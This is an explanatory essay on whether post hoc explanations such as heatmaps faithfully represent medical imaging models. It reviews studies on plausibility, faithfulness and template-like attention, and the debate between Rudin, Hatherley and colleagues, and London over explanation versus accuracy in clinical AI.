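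If a developer picks whichever heatmap method radiologists like best for a finished model, the model makes as many mistakes as before, but they come with more convincing heatmaps. The 2023 paper calls a plausible explanation of a wrong output a "misleading explanation". It compared 16 heatmap methods on a brain tumour task, using 370 test results from five similar networks, and found that methods with more plausible maps on average also produced more misleading ones. This is partly true by definition, since only plausible maps can count as misleading. The methods also differed in faithfulness, although the five most faithful showed the same tendency. Still, a developer who chose the method with the highest plausibility score would have ended up with more misleading heatmaps.

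Plausibility is easier to defend as a goal for training the model itself. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), for example, uses records of where radiologists look to guide a model's training on chest X-rays. If the model learns to rely on the places where the disease is visible, it may make fewer mistakes with new patients. Its accuracy should then rise, but the improvement would be in the model, not in the method that draws the heatmap.

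### Spotting a doubtful output

One argument for plausibility is that doctors need some way to decide when to override a model, and an implausible explanation is a warning. Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons when they would look at a heatmap. Five chose "when I doubt about the prediction from AI", and five said they would use it to verify the model's decisions. The 2023 paper accepts this use but objects to plausibility as a goal in itself. It recommends measuring whether plausible explanations tend to accompany correct outputs.

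Some simple algebra shows why this matters. Let m be the model's accuracy and h the doctor's. The doctor accepts a share a₁ of the model's correct outputs and a share a₀ of its wrong ones, and otherwise makes their own diagnosis. If the doctor is right equally often on all the cases they take over, the accuracy of the two together is

m·a₁ + h·[m(1 − a₁) + (1 − m)(1 − a₀)]

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%. If the doctor accepts 90% of the model's outputs whether they are right or wrong, their combined accuracy is 89%, worse than the model alone. If the doctor accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 45% of the wrong ones, they still accept 90% overall, but combined accuracy rises to 93.5%. When the doctor accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, combined accuracy is a weighted average of the model's and the doctor's, so it can never beat both. The 2023 paper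 proves a theorem to this effect. Making every explanation more plausible raises both acceptance rates together, so at best the doctor always agrees with the model.

Doctors seem to agree with a model more often when its heatmap looks right to them. In data that the paper reanalysed, 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 brain scans, first alone and then with the model's output and a heatmap. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgement. The median rating was 7 when their final decision agreed with the model and 4 when it didn't. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, the paper concludes that plausible heatmaps increase agreement. But a surgeon who had already reached the same diagnosis as the model may have rated its heatmap higher for that reason.

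An implausible explanation can serve as a warning only if it reflects how the model works. Suppose a patient's lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place, and the drain detector raises a false alarm. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain, and the doctor could discount the score at once. An unfaithful one might highlight the top of the lung, where the air usually collects. The doctor would see nothing odd about that and might even look for a faint line.

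An explanation that tracks the model can still fail to warn of the model's mistakes, because they often look no different from its successes. Earlier work by the same group on the brain tumour task found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between a heatmap's plausibility and the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so an implausible heatmap was a weak warning of error. Chapagai and colleagues found almost no such warning in heatmaps that exactly matched a network's last step.

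### The interpretability gap

Even a faithful heatmap shows only where in an image the model responded, so a doctor has to guess which feature it responded to. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call this the interpretability gap in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They add that people tend to assume the model used whatever feature they would have used themselves. If the highlighted area contains both a pleural line and a drain, a radiologist will probably assume the model found the pleural line.

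A wrong answer and a right one can also have nearly the same attention map. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) examines a model that answers questions about medical scans. The paper focuses on questions that the model got wrong when the scan was taken without contrast agent, a substance that makes some tissues stand out, and right when the scan was taken with it. In liver, brain and breast scans, the model's attention was spread over the image in much the same way in both cases. A doctor who saw only the maps would have had little basis for telling the wrong answers from the right ones.

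A caption can make an explanation easier to understand without making it more plausible. The 2023 plausibility paper gives the example of a model that tells bees from flies, with a heatmap that highlights a flower. The heatmap is baffling on its own. Adding the caption "flower" makes it clear that the model is using the background, although no one would call that a good way to recognise a bee. The caption must also be true of the model.

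*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text models built in two stages. The first stage selects words from a document, and the second makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation, because the second stage provably received nothing else. But suppose such a model checks hospital notes for pneumonia. The first stage could determine the diagnosis by itself, then select words near the start of the note for "pneumonia" and near the end for "no pneumonia". The second stage could then make its prediction from the words' positions alone. A doctor who saw "fever" and "cough" highlighted would naturally think that it had used their meaning.

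Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether this could happen with three existing designs, using reviews, news stories and other everyday documents. They trained a separate network to predict each model's output from only the positions of the selected words. On one set of film reviews, it was correct 52% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The positions therefore carry some information about the model's prediction, though Jacovi and Goldberg add that the models may not have used it. They conclude that an explanation, as its readers will understand it, must be faithful to how the model works.

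### Sixteen heatmap methods on brain scans

The 2022 study by Jin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps meet two clinical requirements, that they reflect how the model reached its output and that their plausibility helps a doctor tell good outputs from bad. The task was to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as low or high grade. Each patient has four kinds of MRI scan, which show different properties of the same tissue, and doctors don't treat them equally. One neurosurgeon spent 90% of the reading time on T1C, the scan taken with contrast agent. Jin and colleagues therefore scored each heatmap with a weighted average:

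MSFI = Σ φₘ pₘ / Σ φₘ

Here pₘ is the share of the heat on scan type m that falls inside the tumour, and φₘ is that scan type's importance to the network, calculated with the same game-theory rule as SHAP. The score runs from 0 to 1. On real patients' scans it measures plausibility, because experts drew the tumour outlines.

To measure faithfulness, Jin and colleagues needed a network whose method they knew, so they trained one on synthetic scans. The tumour's shape always matched its grade on T1C scans, matched it 70% of the time on FLAIR scans, and was unrelated to it on the other two types. The network was 99% accurate when only the T1C shapes matched the grade and 0% accurate when only the FLAIR shapes did. It was evidently relying on T1C alone, so a faithful heatmap should place its T1C heat on the tumour. They also ran a removal test on the real scans, measuring how much faster accuracy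 fell when they deleted the warmest areas first than when they deleted areas at random.

| Method | Plausibility, real scans | Faithfulness, synthetic scans | Faithfulness, removal test | Doctors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
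| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

None of the 16 methods did well. On the synthetic scans, 14 of them scored below 0.25. Most were better at the coarser task of ranking the four types of scan by importance. Grad-CAM can't rank them because it produces a single map for all four.

Guided Backpropagation's score on the synthetic scans, the best of any method, is suspicious because its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network. Those maps trace the outlines of objects, and on the synthetic scans the network uses the outline of the tumour. A method could therefore do fairly well on this test while depending very little on the network. The two measures of faithfulness also disagree, since LIME did best on the removal test but came near the bottom on the synthetic scans.

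The doctors' ratings came from the same six neurosurgeons (five residents and one fellow). They gave LIME 0.1 and rated SmoothGrad highest, although SmoothGrad scored 0.03 on the synthetic scans. They disagreed with one another too much for their ratings to support a ranking of the methods (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). But the ratings provide no evidence that doctors can pick out a faithful method by eye.

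The heatmaps were little better at warning doctors that the network was wrong. Plausibility differed significantly between the network's correct and incorrect outputs for 12 of the 16 methods, but the two groups overlapped so heavily that a doctor could have concluded very little from one patient's heatmap. Jin and colleagues also noticed that the doctors tended to assume the heatmaps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion accordingly.

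### Maps that follow average anatomy

A heatmap may highlight the right area mainly because the disease usually appears there, regardless of the individual patient. A pneumothorax is usually near the top of the lung, and an enlarged heart is in roughly the same place in every patient. A map that always highlighted the usual location of a disease would overlap well with most outlines drawn by radiologists, even if it were produced without the patient's X-ray.

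A team led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited the heatmaps of four models that take both images and text (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5). The audit was accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. According to The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, the team compared the heatmaps with areas that radiologists had marked on thousands of public chest X-rays. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, a Russian account of the audit, reports that the team also built simple anatomical templates by averaging over many patients. On typical cases, the models' attention located the disease no better than the templates did. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed that they were responding to the individual X-ray only on atypical cases, where the finding was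 far from its average position. The two LLaVA models didn't show this even on atypical cases.

Two radiologists also judged the maps, on 124 cases. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap score, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma. The researchers suggest that a radiologist wants to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broad map can be more useful than a tight one. If so, overlap isn't a good measure of plausibility, let alone faithfulness. But there were only two radiologists, so the preference may reflect personal taste.

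The template result casts doubt on other studies that count a well-placed map in a model's favour. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial radiology model, reports that the model attended to the correct region in 90.2% of cases from a public set of chest X-rays but answered only 61.2% of them correctly. The report cites this as evidence of "genuine visual grounding", since the model attends to the right region even when its answer is wrong. A template would produce the same pattern. It would also explain why the map moves when the question changes from pneumothorax to rib fractures, which the report presents as a strength. The figures are discouraging for a doctor who hopes to use the map to catch errors. The model answered incorrectly in 38.8% of cases but attended to the wrong region in only 9.8%, so at least 74% of its wrong answers came with a well-placed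 map.

Some of Chapagai and colleagues' figures also fit the idea of a template. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area 58% of the time for one network and 38% for the other, compared with 89% for radiologists asked to mark a single point. The better network's rate was 96% at the training hospital for enlarged hearts, the finding whose position varies least, but 5% on films from Hanoi for pleural thickening, which can occur almost anywhere around the lung.

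Finding out whether the marked area affected the answer requires covering it up. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid small patches of chest X-rays one at a time, recorded which ones changed the answers of several image-and-text models, and compared the results with the models' attention. Attention overlapped with the radiologists' boxes no better than with boxes that had been shifted or placed at random. For one model, LLaVA-RAD, attention did correlate with the patches that affected its answers, but only because hardly any patch did. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

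A model can often be right about a chest radiograph without receiving the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma got 84% of 80 cases right, compared with 81% for a radiologist. If such a model mentioned a pleural line when explaining its answer, the statement might be plausible and even true of the patient, but the line on the film could not have influenced the answer.

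## Whether an approximation of the model can explain it

An explanation that fits on a screen leaves out nearly everything that a network with millions of internal numbers does. Some critics conclude that such an explanation must misrepresent the network and that doctors would be better off without it. Defenders of post hoc explanations reply that science and medicine have always relied on explanations that are not strictly true.

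### Rudin's argument

The best-known version of the criticism comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. By an explanation, Rudin usually means a surrogate model. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and one could use the explanation and throw the model away.
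2. A post hoc explanation of a black box does not equal the black box.
3. So the explanation is wrong about the black box somewhere.
4. The user cannot tell where.
5. So the user cannot trust the explanation, or the black box either.

The third step does not follow for every kind of explanation. Suppose an engineer reports that painting out the pleural line on a certain film lowers the model's score from 0.9 to 0.3. The report may be exactly true, but it covers only one change to one film, so nobody could use it in place of the model. A surrogate, by contrast, gives an output for every patient, so it has many chances to be wrong.

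Users can detect only some kinds of error in a surrogate. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A hospital can catch these cases by running both models on each patient and withholding the explanation when the outputs differ. But when the outputs match, the hospital can't tell from this check whether the surrogate reached its output for the same reason as the model.

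Rudin considers this second kind of error more important, and illustrates it with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data. Race could therefore help predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. An explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could then agree closely with COMPAS's outputs and still be false about what COMPAS computes.

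Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The drain detector flagged 80 of the test films, and all of them also showed a pleural line. "The films this model flags usually show a pleural line" is therefore a true summary, but "flagged because of a pleural line" is a false explanation. The difference matters because the explanation, unlike the summary, gives a doctor reason to expect a flag for a patient who has a pleural line and no drain.

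The last step of the argument is the weakest. A doctor who discards a bad explanation still has whatever evidence there was for the model itself, such as its accuracy on similar patients. The explanation's failure doesn't change how good that evidence is.

### The charge of false understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, make a related criticism of medical AI. They regard post hoc explanations as rationalisations, which need not be the actual reasons for an output or have any causal connection with it. A doctor who reads one gains what they call "ersatz understanding", feeling better informed without knowing any more about the model's inner workings. They expect this to do harm because people work explanations into stories that make them overconfident. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and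 that even experts may be unable to account for the difference. After a mistake, investigators who rely on the explanation are studying an approximation of the function that produced the output.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for research. A scientist may use many rough approximations of a model to generate hypotheses, since the scientist will then test them. A doctor at the bedside usually has no chance to test a hypothesis this way.

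"Post hoc" describes when an explanation is made, and an explanation made afterwards can still have a causal basis. For example, painting out a pleural line and running the model again measures a causal effect. Grad-CAM is also post hoc, and for one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks its map matched the last step exactly. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026, the published version of their 2025 preprint) therefore exaggerates, and concedes more than it needs to, when it sets out the critics' case and says that any match between a post hoc explanation and the model is due to chance. The charge is fair for a written rationale that nobody has checked against the model, and for heatmaps that hardly change when someone randomises the network.

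### What the defence claims

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. They cite a trial in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with heatmaps than with the model's output alone. They also suggest that a doctor can justify a decision by combining an explanation with information about how the developers built and tested the system. They reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black box problem is one problem with one solution. If it is several problems, an explanation can be useful even though it solves only some of them.

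They respond to the objection that explanations encourage overreliance and can be biased by arguing that human explanations have the same problems, and that designers can reduce both risks. A system might show several explanations instead of one, or make the doctor wait thirty seconds or record a diagnosis before seeing the model's output. These measures should help against careless reading, but they do less against a false explanation that agrees with the film. For example, a doctor who waits thirty seconds and then reads "raised because of the pleural line" will look at the film and find a pleural line, even if the model didn't use it.

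The rest of the defence concerns whether an explanation can be false and still give understanding.

### Idealised models in science

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant:

PV = nRT

One can derive the ideal gas law by supposing that gas molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. Both suppositions are false, yet the law explains why a sealed container of gas builds up pressure when heated. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations of AI should be judged similarly. Their purpose is to help people understand a model, and Páez would relax the requirement that they be true because many machine learning models make it impossible to meet. Páez thinks that approximation models are the best way to understand a black box. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*,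 replies to Rudin that science has not historically demanded strict truth.

The ideal gas law shows that a false explanation can be useful, but physicists know which of its assumptions are false and when that matters. For carbon dioxide at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, the law gives the volume to within 1%. At room temperature and about 57 times atmospheric pressure, carbon dioxide turns into a liquid. The law can't predict this because it assumes that molecules don't attract each other, and such molecules would never condense. Engineers who work near that pressure know to use a different equation.

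A doctor who reads "raised because of the pleural line" has not been told what the explanation leaves out or for which patients it fails. For the drain detector, it leaves out the chest drain, which is the only thing that affects the output. A better candidate for an idealisation would be "this model responds only to chest drains", said of a network that responds overwhelmingly to drains and very slightly to the brightness of the film. That statement is also false, but a hospital that acted on it would rarely go wrong.

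Some philosophers of science doubt that falsehoods contribute to understanding, even in physics. They think that only the true parts of an idealisation explain anything, and that the false parts are merely convenient. Whichever side is right, the two statements about the drain detector differ, because only one of them has a true part that a doctor could use. Sullivan also tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations, so the appeal to science was not meant to excuse every approximation.

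### Predicting what the model will do

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can give a doctor some causal understanding of a model. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. They say a doctor with this ability can better judge how much weight to give the output. The argument fits a wider view of understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) defines understanding by what a person can do.

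However, someone can predict a model's outputs well without understanding what causes them, and may then fail to predict how the outputs would change if the input were altered. A doctor who believes that the drain detector responds to pleural lines will predict nearly all of its outputs on the test films, but will wrongly expect every flag to disappear if someone paints out the lines.

Hatherley and colleagues mean the second ability, and they are right that it amounts to causal understanding. But people can learn it from an explanation only if the model's output depends on the factors named in the explanation. Their argument therefore shows only what they set out to show, that an explanation can be valuable without matching the mechanism. It does not support an explanation that names the wrong factor.

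Critics who object that post hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's actual reasoning are asking for more than a doctor needs to predict the model's behaviour. But the approximation that defenders consider enough must still show correctly what the model's output depends on, and many of the heatmaps in use have not passed a test of this.

### Colleagues who cannot explain themselves

Doctors rely every day on explanations from other doctors, and those explanations may also fail to describe how the speaker reached a judgement. In a classic study from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason and, when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered.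 Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by drawing on general ideas about what makes someone prefer a thing, much as an onlooker would. Similarly, a radiologist who reports a pneumothorax "because of the pleural line" may first have noticed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition.

Some clinicians admit that they cannot fully explain their own decisions. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies. An AI researcher in one of them called clinicians "black boxes too", and a pathologist in another said, "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us". Abgrall and colleagues observe that a doctor's decision to admit a patient to intensive care often involves intuition or implicit bias that the doctor could not fully explain. Hatherley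 and colleagues ask why critics should hold software to a higher standard.

Doctors seldom trust a colleague mainly because of the colleague's explanations. A radiologist has spent years learning to find pneumothoraces, with and without drains. Even if the radiologist is wrong about what prompted one diagnosis, other doctors can still expect a competent reading of the next film. A model's general competence may itself be in doubt. A model that detects chest drains instead of pneumothoraces can give the same explanation as the radiologist, yet miss every untreated pneumothorax.

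A colleague's mistakes are also familiar. Doctors know that faint pneumothoraces are easy to miss, because they miss them too, and they can look twice at a difficult film. A model may fail where no human reader would. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes models for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays, many of which relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. He also describes an eye-screening model that had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A doctor who judged these models by the standards of a human colleague would not have thought to check the position of the shoulders or the lighting. The comparison with human experts doesn't establish how much worse doctors are at anticipating a model's errors than a colleague's, which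 is an empirical question.

*AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that another difference is that we can question a human about a decision. But Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were also questioned, and their answers about position were wrong. Questioning may bring out further reasons for a diagnosis without revealing what caused it. In this respect a model is easier to investigate than a person. An engineer can show it the same film with and without the drain as often as necessary without it remembering the previous version, which is impossible with a radiologist.

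The comparison therefore supports a higher standard for models, at least where testing is easy. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) also argues that even if people's stated reasons often differ from their actual ones, that doesn't justify accepting the same from AI. Grote reports the further objection that faults in technical systems come from people's design choices, so someone has to be able to examine the technical details. A flawed model can also affect more patients than a radiologist with a bad habit, who works in one department, because a hospital chain could install the same drain detector everywhere in a week.

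### The insincere manager

In a note, Hatherley and colleagues discuss an example they credit to Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen. A manager turns down a proposal to improve an organisation's technical infrastructure, saying there isn't enough money. This is true, but the manager's actual reason is a worry about how the change would affect their own role. Hatherley and colleagues grant that the lack of money justifies the decision regardless of the manager's motive. The stated reason is still a poor guide to action, because the manager would refuse even if money became available. An employee who believed the manager might spend months raising funds for nothing.

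The drain detector's explanation has the same defect. When a film shows both a pleural line and a drain, the line is real and is a good reason to suspect a pneumothorax. A hospital that believes the explanation might buy a machine that takes sharper films, expecting the model to catch more cases because fainter lines would show up. The new films would show more lines, but the model would miss as many untreated patients as before. The explanation would also mislead a doctor whose patient's lung has re-expanded. Once the line has gone, the doctor will expect the flag to go too, but it will stay until somebody removes the drain.

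The concession damages the defence more than its place in a note suggests. Hatherley and colleagues say that explanations help doctors to predict how a model will respond to changes and to explain their AI-assisted reasoning to patients. An insincere justification doesn't help with the first purpose. It hinders the second if the doctor tells a patient that the model raised the alarm because of the line, since the patient then has a false belief about the model too. The line can still be evidence about this patient, but the doctor gets that evidence from the film and would have it without the model.

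### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's remedy is to avoid the problem by using models that people can read. A readable model is its own explanation, so there is nothing for the explanation to misrepresent. One way to obtain such a model is to penalise complexity during training. The computer searches for the rule f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of conditions in f)

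With λ = 0.01, the computer adds a condition only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The result may be a short list of if-then rules, or a point score like those doctors already work out by hand. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age, sex and past offences, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. Shorter forms are also less likely to contain clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

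A readable model also makes it easier to account for facts the model lacks. A doctor who can see that a risk score ignores a patient's recent fall can adjust for it. With a black box, the doctor doesn't know whether the score already reflects the fall through some other measurement.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when each input has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin also expects accurate readable models to exist in many fields, because many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that if the set is large, it probably contains at least one readable model, though finding it may take a great deal of computing. This would help in medicine, because a doctor who can read both a line detector and a drain detector can choose the line detector when the two are equally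 accurate on the available films.

X-rays are harder because a single pixel means nothing. A point score could give two points for a visible pleural line, but the line has to be found first. If a neural network finds it, the score is readable but depends on a black box. For images, Rudin therefore recommends networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, called prototypes, and add up the weighted similarities. The doctor sees the same prototypes that the network used. However, an ordinary network still computes the similarities. If a prototype shows both a line and a drain, the doctor can see that the new X-ray resembles it, but not in what way.

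Grote favours readable models on balance but raises several difficulties with them. A decision tree with enough branches is no longer readable. Regression models and trees are unlikely to match the best neural networks on medical images, so the remaining option is hybrids such as the prototype networks. Grote examines one that Alina Barnett, Rudin and others developed to tell malignant from benign masses on mammograms. Radiologists had marked the edges of masses on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for using irrelevant areas. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the network readable. He adds that nobody had yet shown that radiologists make fewer mistakes with the model's help.

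Grote also questions the distinction between readable models and post hoc explanations. A heatmap built into a network's last layers isn't obviously more faithful than one added afterwards. Readability also doesn't ensure that anyone will notice a fault. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot errors even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

How much accuracy to give up for a readable model depends on the decision. Babic and colleagues would accept a black box for detecting irregular heart rhythms if it is more accurate, since the patient mainly needs the right answer. For a system that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would prefer a readable model even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a clear and fair procedure. Grote is more cautious about black boxes in general, and would prefer a model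 whose behaviour is reasonably well understood and stable across hospitals to one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others.

### Whether to give up on explanation

Rudin grants that post hoc explanations can be useful. One research team noticed that its pneumonia network was responding to the word "portable", printed on X-rays from mobile machines. Rudin comments that with a readable model, "or even an explainable model", such a fault would never have gone unnoticed. That seems optimistic about both kinds of model, because people in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues often failed to spot a shortcut that nobody had described to them. Still, if an approximate explanation can expose a fault, it has some value.

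Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, treat the failures of current explanation methods as a reason to improve them. They observe that statisticians have not abandoned significance tests even though many researchers misuse p-values. They recommend, for example, that SHAP no longer feed the model unrealistic combinations of values, which are part of the reason attackers can fool the method. Like Rudin, they would use a simple, readable model wherever possible.

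Their argument that an unreliable method can be useful depends on its users knowing how it fails. Users of heatmaps often lack this knowledge. Cinà and colleagues accept that a heatmap leaves the doctor guessing what the model recognised, but they expect explanations to work better with health records, where a highlighted glucose value has a plain meaning. This is an advantage, and it makes the explanation easy to test, since a doctor could enter a normal glucose value and see whether the risk score falls. But a clear label doesn't guarantee that the model used the value, as Chen and colleagues' example of body mass index shows.

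Cinà and colleagues also answer those who would rely on clinical trials alone. They agree that no explanation can replace a trial, but trials are slow and expensive, and a model that passes one may become unreliable when the patients or the equipment change. Before a trial begins, an explanation can help developers discard a model that relies on something medically absurd. For example, a developer who learned that a pneumothorax model was responding to chest drains would know, without enrolling any patients, that it was unfit for an emergency department.

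## Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

A doctor deciding whether to insert a chest drain wants to know whether inserting it would be right. An answer to that question need not mention the model, and the doctor may not care how well an explanation represents it. Some philosophers and doctors think this is the kind of answer doctors should ask for, and that the dispute about faithfulness is largely irrelevant.

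### Reasons that move and reasons that support

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) distinguishes explanatory or motivating reasons, which are why somebody acted, from normative or justificatory reasons, which bear on whether the act was right. For example, a doctor might prescribe an antibiotic mainly to end a difficult appointment. If the patient has a bacterial infection that the drug will cure, the infection still justifies the prescription. A model has no motives, so the closest thing it has to a motivating reason is whatever its output depends on.

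*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes a cancer patient, Hal, for whom a model recommends palliative care, which eases symptoms, over chemotherapy. The model gives heavy weight to Hal's badminton playing, because badminton happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. Palliative care is still better for Hal, because he has settled his affairs and chemotherapy would give him six more months with a great deal of suffering.

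The same recommendation can be wrong for a patient even when the model works soundly. Sal, another of their patients, is as ill as Hal but wants to live to see her daughter give birth in six months. Suppose the hospital replaces the model with one that ignores badminton and correctly estimates how much time and suffering each treatment would bring. If the new model recommends palliative care to Sal because most patients would refuse more suffering in exchange for more time, its recommendation is wrong for her.

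A faithful explanation would tell Hal about the badminton. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that he might then refuse palliative care and end up worse off. The hospital still needs to know about the badminton, because a justification covers only one decision. The model will also assess other badminton players, and chemotherapy will be better for some of them.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

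In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London published the best-known argument for setting explanation aside. As Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) recount it in *“Just” accuracy?*, medicine often lacks knowledge of causes, and doctors rightly use effective treatments without knowing how they work. London's examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and lithium, which steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, though nobody is yet certain how. Doctors are justified in prescribing these drugs by evidence that patients who take them do better. London applies the same standard to models, arguing that a doctor may use one without an explanation if careful testing shows that it is accurate.

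*Ethics of AI in Medicine* agrees that "what matters most is justification, not explanation". It compares a model to a hammer, since we ask whether the person using a hammer did a good job, not how the hammer works. On this view, justifying a treatment requires adequate research and values that the patient endorses, such as a longer life. Statins, which the article lists beside aspirin, are a poor example of a treatment justified without knowing how it works, because the biochemist Akira Endo found the first one by searching for substances that block an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol. But the general point doesn't depend on statins, and *Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine*, a 2026 article for ear, nose and throat doctors, repeats it.

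London adds that demanding explanations can harm patients if it leads hospitals to choose less accurate models. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, turn this into a mathematical argument. Let F be all the models that could perform a task, E those that people can understand, and A(f) the accuracy of model f. Since E is part of F,

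max A(f) over E ≤ max A(f) over F

This is true, but it doesn't help much in judging any particular purchase. Developers never search the whole of F, and Rudin claimed that the best model they can find in E is often as good as the best they can find anywhere. The inequality also doesn't count against post hoc explanations, because they don't change the model.

Test results can be a good reason to use a model, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Few models have such evidence. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, cite a review that found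 86 randomised trials of medical AI in five years. Of these, 81% reported a positive outcome, but the median trial had only 359 patients, and most took place at a single centre. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that fertility clinics began using AI to select embryos from time-lapse video without any randomised comparison with human embryologists.

### Why a model is unlike a drug

A drug that works in one hospital usually works in another, because patients' bodies are much the same in both. A model's input also depends on the scanner, the lighting and the local habits of treatment. Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 papers on the dispute, quote the objection that a model's performance can therefore drop sharply even in another hospital in the same city. Boge and Mosig mention a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise films from an emergency-room machine, because pneumonia was more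 common among the patients imaged there. In a hospital without that machine, the model would lose whatever accuracy it gained this way.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures are faults in the model and its training data, and that hospitals can detect these faults if developers are open about how they built and tested the model. Doctors can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they would with the people in a drug trial. Blackman and Veerapen add that a model with an explanation may transfer to new settings just as badly.

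The drain detector is a problem for this reply. It did well on the test films but missed every collapsed lung in the emergency department. A doctor who compared the two groups of patients by age, sex and ethnicity might have seen no difference. The important difference was the drain, and with an explanation that correctly identified it, the hospital would have known which patients to test the model on. A trial in the emergency department would also have exposed the fault, even if nobody understood the cause. But a hospital can't run a new trial for every ward and scanner, so someone has to judge which changes are likely to matter.

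Another objection in Blackman and Veerapen's review is that doctors know why they are prescribing a drug, even when they don't know how it works. A psychiatrist doesn't know how lithium works, but prescribes it because the patient has bipolar disorder and resembles the people it helped in trials. If a black box recommends lithium, the psychiatrist may not know the reason. The comparison with drugs therefore justifies using a treatment without knowing how it works in the body, but not without knowing why this patient should have it.

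Boge and Mosig argue that trials leave important questions open even for treatments. In the eighteenth century, the naval doctor James Lind showed in a trial that lemons cure scurvy, but nobody knew why. Lemon juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. Unexplained failures like these kept the remedy in dispute for more than a century, until the discovery of vitamin C explained when and why the juice would fail.

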